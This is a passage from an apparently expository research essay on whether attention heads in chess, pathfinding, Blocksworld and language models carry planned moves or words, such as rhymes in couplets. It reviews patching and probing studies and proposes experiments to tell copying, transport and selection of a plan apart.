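The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and setting this one to zero had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Zeroing a weight in this way leaves the head's other weights unchanged, unlike blocking attention before the softmax.

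Even so, this weight has no large effect in most puzzles. The selection also favored puzzles in which the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that L12H12 matters most in these puzzles. When all three moves end on different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

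In longer puzzles, L12H12 also seems to carry information from the fifth move's square, and another head, L12H17, contributes more when the line does not end in checkmate. Cruz also found that in positions with two good lines of play, L12H12 linked the third move to the first separately within each line. The link could be strong even when Leela ranked a different first move higher, so the head seems to carry information about candidate moves, including some that the network does not choose. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

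Other heads help work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to other squares, helping the model represent what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked attention to the third move's square in all heads of the matching type, except attention from the square where that piece started. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or for a random square, made little difference.

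They also trained a probe with the same form as an attention score. Given the square where the first move ends, it identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. A match between query and key could therefore be enough to pick the right square out of 64. But the probe learned its own matrices, so its accuracy doesn't show that L12H12 makes this selection. Leela also has a feed-forward network that reads the entire board and adds its output to the attention scores, so the selection may partly happen there.

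The network may not play a good continuation even when it has information about one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the single-weight ablation on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails there or works but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Researchers can follow almost the whole calculation in a small transformer that finds paths through trees. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the connections of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root, where the path starts. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, and it did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

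The first step has to lead towards the goal, so the model works backward from there. Suppose the path is 4 → 9 → 2 → 7, with 7 as the goal. The prompt lists each connection as a pair of tokens, such as "2" and "7":

1. The head in layer 1 copies the first node of each pair to the position of the second. At the last position of the prompt, it also copies in the goal, 7.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the pair that ends in 7 and copies its first node, 2.
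3. The head in layer 3 finds the pair that ends in 2 and copies 9.

The model can now output 9, the node directly below the root. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads after layer 1 deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse. If A B appeared earlier in the context, a deduction head that has B retrieves A. Each head only looks up a connection and copies a node, but the result enters the next head's query and determines what that head looks up. Finding the first step therefore takes several heads working in sequence.

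To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree. The two trees shared only the node the head was supposed to retrieve, such as the one two connections above the goal. Performance stayed close to 100% for paths of up to five connections. This is strong evidence about what the heads carry, because the replacement would have removed any other information the model needed.

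With its six layers, the model can take only five steps up the tree. For longer paths, the model also starts from other nodes and stores the partial paths at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Patching these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four connections and a large effect on paths of more than five. Gemma 3 27B uses the line break in a similar way to store the rhyme.

The last two heads also provide a shortcut that favors child nodes from which the path can continue. They attend to every connection except those that start at the current node. Each connection they read raises the score of its upper node and lowers the score of its lower node:

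| Type of node | Raised as an upper node | Lowered as a lower node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children of its own | yes | no | favored |
| Dead end elsewhere in the tree | no | yes | disfavored |
| Other node with children | yes | yes | roughly unchanged |

The heads never compare the nodes with one another. The preference comes from adding up simple contributions to their scores.

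This model was trained only on this task and had one head per layer, which left little room for backup heads, so large language models may solve the same problem differently. A model that writes down each step may also not need several layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a transformer with one layer and one head that outputs the path from the goal to the root. At each step, the head attends to the parent of the node the model has just written, so the model follows the path through its written output instead of through intermediate layers.

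### Stacking blocks

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for planning in two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They trained the models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of colored blocks one at a time. The prompt gives the starting arrangement, the goal and the steps so far, and the model fills in the next color. On the hardest puzzles, with six steps and six blocks, the two models completed 61% and 63% of plans correctly. The analysis uses 400 correct examples.

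In the middle layers, the attention output at the last token already predicted the model's answer more often than the feed-forward output did. To find out where the information came from, the researchers estimated how much the loss depends on each attention weight by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The estimates were high for attention to the goal description at every step of the plan, and at later steps they were also high for attention to recent steps.

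Men and colleagues sum these estimates over all heads in a layer before taking the absolute value, so two heads with opposite effects could cancel out. Their result describes where attention as a whole gets its information and doesn't identify any particular head.

They also present two findings as evidence that the models look ahead. In the first, a probe on Llama-2-7B predicted the sixth color at the first step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing evenly among six colors. But the prompt contains the goal, which restricts what the last step can be, so the probe may have learned a regularity in the goal rather than detected a plan.

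For the second finding, the researchers hid the colors in earlier steps by setting their attention keys to zero. When they made only the second step visible again, the probability of the correct sixth color rose by 0.24 in Vicuna-7B. They conclude that the model is not greedy, meaning it doesn't consider only the next action. I don't think this follows. In one of their examples, a white block lies on a gray one. The first two steps move the white block to the table, and the third picks up the gray block. Even a greedy model would need the information that the white block is gone before it could pick up the gray one. Earlier steps can therefore help with later ones simply because they determine the current arrangement.

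The method also hides the colors only partly, because a key of zero gives a score of zero, and the softmax still assigns some attention to a position with that score.

Two studies of other tasks also use units that combine the contributions of many heads. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a model's hidden states to estimate how far ahead it plans, for example while it searches for a path. Nainani and colleagues traced features in Gemma-2-2B to study planning in code.

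*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does separate individual heads, in a model that processes both images and text. It compares them with an earlier ranking of "gaze heads", based on where heads attend while the model describes comic strips:

| Role | Heads | In the top 100 of the earlier ranking | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the next panel | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Relay information | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
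| Bind information together, including query and key heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Choose the language | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

Ranking heads by their attention to the relevant part of the image therefore finds most of the heads that read it but few of the others. Ranking rhyme heads by their attention to the rhyme word has the same limit.

### Comparing two numbers through attention

The clearest case of attention doing more than retrieval is in predicting line breaks. A model that continues a text with limited line width, such as an old email, has to predict where each line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens without any information about their length, but it has to determine how many characters the current line contains and how many fit.

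Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text whose lines hold up to 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

At each token, the model represents the number of characters so far as a point on a curve in the residual stream. At each newline, a similar curve represents the width of the line that has just ended. Some attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two. The query comes from the current count and the key from the line width, and the head's matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that the query and key match when the count is slightly below the width.

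A circle is enough to show how this works. Let a count $c$ correspond to an angle of $2c$ degrees and a width $k$ to an angle of $2k$ degrees. If the query matrix turns the count forward by the equivalent of $\varepsilon$ characters, the product of query and key is

$$q \cdot k' = S\cos\big(2^\circ (k - c - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $k'$ is the key vector and $S$ sets the scale. The score depends only on $k - c$, the number of characters remaining, although neither position contains that number. With invented values of $S = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, and one competing position with a score of 97, the head behaves as follows:

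| Line width | Count | Characters remaining | Score for the newline | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 64.3 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 94.0 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 99.5 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 42 | 38 | 40.7 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 99.5 | 0.92 |

A character count of 42 gives a weight of 0.92 or almost zero, depending on the line width. If the model represented the count and the width along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. Haiku's curve for the character count occupies about six dimensions, which separates nearby counts better than a circle would.

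As the line gets longer, the head's attention weight $a$ on the newline changes while the value $v$ it reads there stays the same, so the information is in $a$. The heads in Gemma 2 9B instead seem to keep $a$ steady while $v$ varies with the rhyme.

A single head's score is ambiguous. In the example, 2 and 8 characters remaining produce the same score because both are three away from $\varepsilon$. A second head with $\varepsilon = 12$ would score them differently. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a more precise estimate. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this estimate. Removing the directions that represent the characters remaining hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a newline, and inserting the average activations for a different number of characters changed whether it broke the line. These experiments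 tested the heads' combined output rather than each head separately.

Attention also helps produce the character count. Several heads in the first layer start each line attending to the last newline and shift to recent tokens as the line grows. They estimate the count at about four characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. Five of these heads together account for 93% of the variation in the count.

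The researchers also used this account to disrupt the model's line-break prediction. In files that record changes to code, "@@" can mark a point from which to count. They inserted it into the aluminum text without changing the line length. Counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one then also attended to "@@", and the model became less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

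The boundary heads respond the same way whether the next word is "aluminum" or "tin", since both versions of the line have 42 characters. Later features, not these heads, determine whether to break the line by combining the space remaining with the length of the word the model expects to write. The model already represents the expected word at "called", where it predicts the newline, so no head has to copy it there from an earlier planning position.

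### "An accountant" and the word already at the output position

Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar case in Qwen-3 with the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". They found features for "accountant" at "is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an".

Suppressing these features made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly. Multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it, while multiplying random features did not help. When the correct article was "a", neither change had much effect, probably because the models already tend to output "a". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

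Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for "accountant" raise the score of "an" directly, because their vectors point partly towards that token. They changed these features while holding all others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could respond, so the "accountant" features probably work largely through other features that promote the article. All of this can happen in successive layers at "is", so the planned noun can influence the word before it without any head carrying it from one position to another.

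Heads still have to bring the information about financial records to "is", much as they do when a model recalls a fact. Hanna and Ameisen don't identify these heads. The heads may supply only the description, and later layers may then derive "accountant" from it.

After the model writes "an", the output position is one token further on. A head at "an" could then read "accountant" from "is", or the model could derive the noun again from the description. The choice of article doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Blocking attention from "an" to "is" would be a first test, although a model that normally reads the noun there might still derive it again. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues steered the answer at the end of a question, before the position where the model chooses the article, so some head had to carry the answer forward. They name L39H13 as the candidate.

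## Does any head carry a decision, or do they all copy?

A head can carry a planned word to the output position without helping to choose it. In Claude's couplet about the carrot, "rabbit" and "habit" would both have rhymed, and something in the model favored "rabbit". The experiments on couplets mostly test whether heads carry a rhyme to the output. Whether a head also makes the choice depends on where in the model the choice happens, and there are three plausible accounts of where that is.

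### Where the choice could happen

On the transport account, features at the source determine the planned word and heads only move it. The best support comes from Claude, whose "rabbit" features are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Gemma 2 9B also fits this account. Its heads L30H3 and L31H15 attend to the same two positions throughout the second line, so a new rhyme mainly changes what they copy.

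On the selection account, a head makes the choice by attending to one position instead of another. The name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this, since they promote whichever name they attend to. In Claude, different heads attend to "banana" depending on whether the color in the question is right for a banana. Attention can therefore do more than copy information from a fixed position.

The words that could end a couplet are harder for a head to choose between, because they may all be represented at the same position. Suppose that the vector at the line break contains "rabbit" with strength $r$ along a direction $d_R$, and "habit" with strength $s$ along $d_H$. A head that gives this position an attention weight of $a$ adds

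$$a\,W_O W_V\,(r\,d_R + s\,d_H) = a r\,(W_O W_V d_R) + a s\,(W_O W_V d_H)$$

Raising $a$ strengthens both words equally. The matrix $W_O W_V$ may pass on "rabbit" more strongly than "habit", but it does so in every text. A single head therefore can't favor "rabbit" in one poem and "habit" in another unless $r$ and $s$ already differ, in which case something else has made the choice. Two heads could do it together if one passed on mainly "rabbit", the other passed on mainly "habit", and their queries determined which of them attended to the line break in a given poem. Nobody has reported such a pair in a couplet.

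On the sum account, no single component determines the choice. Many heads and feed-forward layers raise or lower the scores of the two words, and the choice depends on the total. Suppose that one head adds 0.6 logits to the score of "rabbit" relative to "habit", another adds 0.2, and a feed-forward layer subtracts 0.7. "Rabbit" then leads by 0.1. Removing either head would put "habit" ahead, so each head looks decisive in an ablation, although each only contributes to the total. If the model samples its words, a lead of 0.1 logits gives "rabbit" a probability of only about 52% against "habit", so the outcome depends on the random draw.

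The three accounts aren't mutually exclusive. The same model might select a rhyme word at the line break in one poem and compute it from a sum at the end of the line in another.

### Four criteria and the heads they apply to

The accounts make different predictions about what a head writes and what happens when researchers change it. These lead to four criteria:

1. The head's output specifies a later word, such as "rabbit", and not just the word the head reads.
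2. Changing that output changes the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.
3. The head favors one of several words that are still possible, and which one it favors depends on the text.
4. The head's effect does not reduce to copying the sound of the rhyme word.

A head that specifies a later word carries more than a sound. But a head could carry more than a sound without specifying a word. For example, it could carry the subject of the poem, which makes some rhymes more likely than others. A head makes a planning decision only if it selects among candidate words, but it can carry a planned word without doing so.

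For heads outside rhyme, the table applies the criteria to the nearest equivalent, such as a later chess move.

| Heads | Specify a later word | Change the words in between | Select among candidates | Carry more than sound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads in Gemma 3 27B | not tested | not measured | no sign | not tested | carry a rhyme to the line break |
| L30H3 and L31H15 in Gemma 2 9B | not tested | yes | no sign | not tested | carry a rhyme that affects earlier words |
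| L39H13 in Gemma 2 9B | possibly | possibly | not tested | probably | may carry a planned answer |
| Five heads in each Qwen3 model | not tested | not tested | only when to read | not tested | probably fetch the rhyme near the end of the line |
| L21:H5 in Gemma 2 2B | not tested | not tested | not shown | not tested | probably reads the rhyme word, effect unknown |
| Phoneme mover in Llama 3.2 1B | no | does not apply | no sign | no sign | carries a sound |
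| L12H12 in Leela Chess Zero | yes, a later move | yes, the first move | apparently not | does not apply | carries possible moves |
| Boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | does not apply | no, they compare two numbers | does not apply | compute the space left in a line |

No head meets all four criteria, mostly because researchers have not run the necessary tests. L12H12 comes closest to carrying a plan, since Leela's first move can depend on the later move that this head reads. But it also links moves in lines of play that Leela rejects, so the choice between lines probably happens elsewhere.

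The "yes" for Gemma 2 9B applies only to the effect on the next word. Maar and colleagues did not let the patched model finish the line, so their test does not show whether patching also changes the final rhyme.

L21:H5 is in the table because its attention shifts when the rhyme changes, as it would have to in a head that selects. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin varied the strength of the swap from 0 to 20. Attention changed roughly in proportion to the strength and leveled off at about 15, without any sudden switch. This looks more like a gradual disturbance than a choice between two positions. However, the shifts in L21:H5 are so small that even a head capable of switching might respond almost linearly over this range.

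### The rhyme family is already in the first line

Researchers have tested rhyme-carrying heads by replacing one rhyme family with another, or by stopping the heads from reading the first line. Neither test shows whether the heads carry a planned word or only a sound. Suppose a model plans to end a line with "night" after "fright" and with "appear" after "fear". Inserting a head's output from the "fear" couplet into the "fright" couplet could change the ending because the head carries "appear", or because it carries only the sound of "fear" and a later layer selects a word that rhymes with it.

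This matters because the model doesn't have to choose the rhyme family. The first line determines it, just as the sentence about Mary and John contains the name that GPT-2 small has to produce. So moving the sound of "fear" to the end of the second line is retrieval, even if the sound passes through the line break. But the model does have to choose "appear" at some point, because that word isn't in the first line and many other words also rhyme with "fear".

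Counting rhymes doesn't show whether a head carries a chosen word or only a rhyme sound. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at "doom" with those from "dread", one completion was "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". Their measure counted this as a success, but it would have counted any other rhyme for "dread" too, so a head that supplied only the vowel and the final consonant could score perfectly.

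The experiment by Maar and colleagues on "night" and "light" keeps the rhyme family constant, so it comes closer to isolating a planned word. They derived the steering vectors from couplets whose first lines Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to suggest one of the two words. The vectors changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

The larger effect in Gemma 3 27B does not establish that this model plans particular words at the line break. First lines that strongly suggest "night" probably mention sleep, stars or darkness, and those that suggest "light" probably mention lamps or the sun. The vector would then carry the subject along with any planned word, and the subject alone could favor one ending. The experiment also changed the whole residual stream at the line break, so even if the model had planned a word, the result would not identify which heads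 carried it.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering changes a later word only by changing the words before it, a possibility that applies to couplets too. They asked Gemma 3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". The model normally continues with "are 3". For this question, steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The "1" could have followed from the "is", so they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have affected the number by some route other than the verb. The effect was weak across the test questions, with only 9% of answers changing from "3" to "1", and they did not look for the heads involved.

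### Two poems with the same rhyme

To find out whether a head carries a planned word, researchers could swap its output between two poems that have the same rhyme family but lead to different words. With the carrot couplet, the test would work like this:

1. Find a second first line that also ends in "had to grab it" but leads the model to "habit", perhaps one about a cigarette. Check that the model reliably writes "rabbit" after one line and "habit" after the other.
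2. Start both second lines with the same words, such as "His hunger was".
3. Run the cigarette poem and store the output of the candidate heads. For heads that work at the line break, this means their output there. For heads that read from the second line, it means their output at "was".
4. Run the carrot poem, insert the stored outputs at the same position, and let the model finish the line.

A head that carries only the sound of "grab it" would deliver nearly the same vector in both poems, so the line should still end in "rabbit". If the line ends in "habit" instead, the head must have carried information that differs between the poems.

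The first lines should end in the same word, not merely in words that rhyme, because poems usually avoid rhyming a word with itself. If one first line ended in "night" and the other in "light", a head that copied the identity of the first line's last word could lead later layers to avoid repeating it. The last word of the second line would then change even though the head had only copied from the first.

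The poems must still differ somewhere, because identical text produces identical activations. In this pair, one poem is about a carrot and the other is about a cigarette, and a head could copy that subject. A third poem about a cigarette, with an unrelated rhyme, provides a control. If inserting the head's output from this poem raises "habit" relative to "rabbit" by as much as the original patch does, the head probably carries the subject. The unrelated rhyme should lower the scores of both words, so comparing them removes most of its effect.

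| What the head carries | Output from a poem with another rhyme | Output from the "habit" poem | Output from the cigarette poem with an unrelated rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | rhyme changes | still "rabbit" | no gain for "habit" over "rabbit" |
| Subject | rhyme stays | may change to "habit" | "habit" gains on "rabbit" |
| Planned word | rhyme changes | changes to "habit" | little or no gain |

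The experiment also needs a control for the words in between. If the patch makes the model write "a powerful" after "His hunger was", those two words alone may lead it to "habit". The researchers could add "a powerful" to the unpatched carrot poem and count how often it ends in "habit", as Maar and colleagues did with "is". If the unpatched poem ends in "habit" less often than the patched one, the head affects the ending through more than those two words.

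A positive result would show that the head carries a planned word, but not that it chose the word. To test for selection, researchers could patch the head's attention weights and its values separately. If the ending changes with the values, the head copies a word chosen elsewhere. If it changes with the weights, the head's output depends on which positions it attends to, and researchers would then need to find what sets its query.

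Before testing individual heads, it would make sense to swap the two poems' entire residual streams at the line break. If that doesn't change the word, the heads that write there can't be supplying a planned word that the model uses. In Gemma 3 27B, the five heads should then be patched together, because patching them one at a time had no effect even on the rhyme.

Gemma 2 9B is a less promising model for this test, but an effect could still be measurable. If L30H3 and L31H15 carried the same share of the 20-point effect on single words as they did of the effect on rhyme, patching them would change the word in about 12% to 19% of lines. This is a rough estimate because those shares are in logits. With 500 lines per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so an effect of this size would be easy to detect.

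Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Claude, using features instead of heads. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit". The two words rhyme, so a change in sound can't explain the switch, though a change in subject might.

### Preparing for later tokens and reusing earlier work

When a head brings a rhyme to the line break, the model may or may not be preparing for the end of the next line. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model might have information at one token that helps it at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and later tokens happen to need the same information.

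The two can look identical in a finished model, so Wu and colleagues compared models trained in different ways. Normal training uses the error at a later token to adjust what the model computes at earlier tokens as well. Their "myopic" training blocks this adjustment. Later tokens can still read from earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier computation to help them.

An experiment with an artificial task showed that transformers can learn to compute values in advance for later positions. The model received a random number $x_n$ at each position. The right output was usually $x_n$, but sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help with the output there, but it greatly reduces the work at later positions. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the normal model's scaled error was 0.003. The myopic model's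 was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. The loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size, which suggests that larger models prepare more. These losses are averages over ordinary text, in which couplets are presumably rare, so a model could prepare its rhymes and still show almost no gap.

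Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues did. In tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Wu and colleagues let heads keep learning which keys and values to compute from earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the training signal after the keys and values, which would also stop heads from learning what to copy.

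Rofin and colleagues also compared how each feature they studied in Gemma 2 2B affects later tokens with how it affects the next one. The features that mattered more for later tokens contributed less to a linear predictor of upcoming tokens, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This is another reason to be careful with probes, because a later word may be easy to decode from features that the model uses mainly for the next token.

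Their paper also suggests another explanation for a rhyme at the line break. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so behavior learned because it helps at one position can also appear where it doesn't help. If a head learns to fetch the rhyme at the end of the second line, it may also fetch it at the line break. This could explain why probes find the rhyme at the line break in large Qwen3 and Llama models that don't use it there, although nobody has tested this for rhyme.

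The distinction between preparation and reuse doesn't settle whether a head carries a plan. Induction depends on an earlier head that records which token came before, and this record is often useful only later. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic models could not learn a task that requires such a record. The head that makes the record is preparing for later tokens, but it only copies. In contrast, the "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 represent a planned word but are also immediately useful, because the next token has to be "an". A model could therefore plan a word without any pre-caching.

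For the five heads in Gemma 3 27B, all three explanations remain possible. The rhyme might be at the line break to prepare for the end of the line, because it already helps predict the first word, or because the heads fetch it wherever their queries match. Myopic training could in principle distinguish between these explanations, but it would require retraining a model with 27 billion parameters.

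### Copying a plan and carrying it

A head that only copies a plan still carries it, which is why the criteria treat selection separately. If Claude has selected "rabbit" at the line break, a head that brings "rabbit" to the output position carries a planned word. The evidence must therefore show that the source contains a plan. A name mover also copies something that determines the next word, but it doesn't carry a plan to write "Mary". The head in Claude would differ because it reads a word that the model has selected but not yet written.

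Hanna and Ameisen note that the planning features in Qwen3 seem to represent the planned word in general, not just when the model is planning it. A head that copies "rabbit" from a line break could therefore be the same head that copies it from a sentence about rabbits. If so, cataloging what the head does across many texts would not reveal that it sometimes carries plans.

A related objection is that a rhyme family is already a rough plan. It fits Maar and colleagues' definition, and even Hanna and Ameisen, who use a narrower one, count steering Qwen3 towards a new rhyme as forward planning. By this standard, L30H3 and L31H15 in Gemma 2 9B carry part of a plan, and that part influences the words before the rhyme. But these heads have not been shown to carry a choice, because the rhyme family follows from the first line and the model still has to find a word.

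The best evidence that some head carries a chosen word comes from Claude, though nobody has identified the head. The second line begins "His hunger was" both with and without the "rabbit" features, but the next word is "like" with them and "a" without them. Since the text up to that point is the same, the difference must have come from the altered activations at the line break, and only attention heads could have brought it to "was". Kamath and colleagues' head loadings could show which heads these are. Swapping those heads' outputs between a "rabbit" poem and a "habit" poem would then test whether they carry the word itself.
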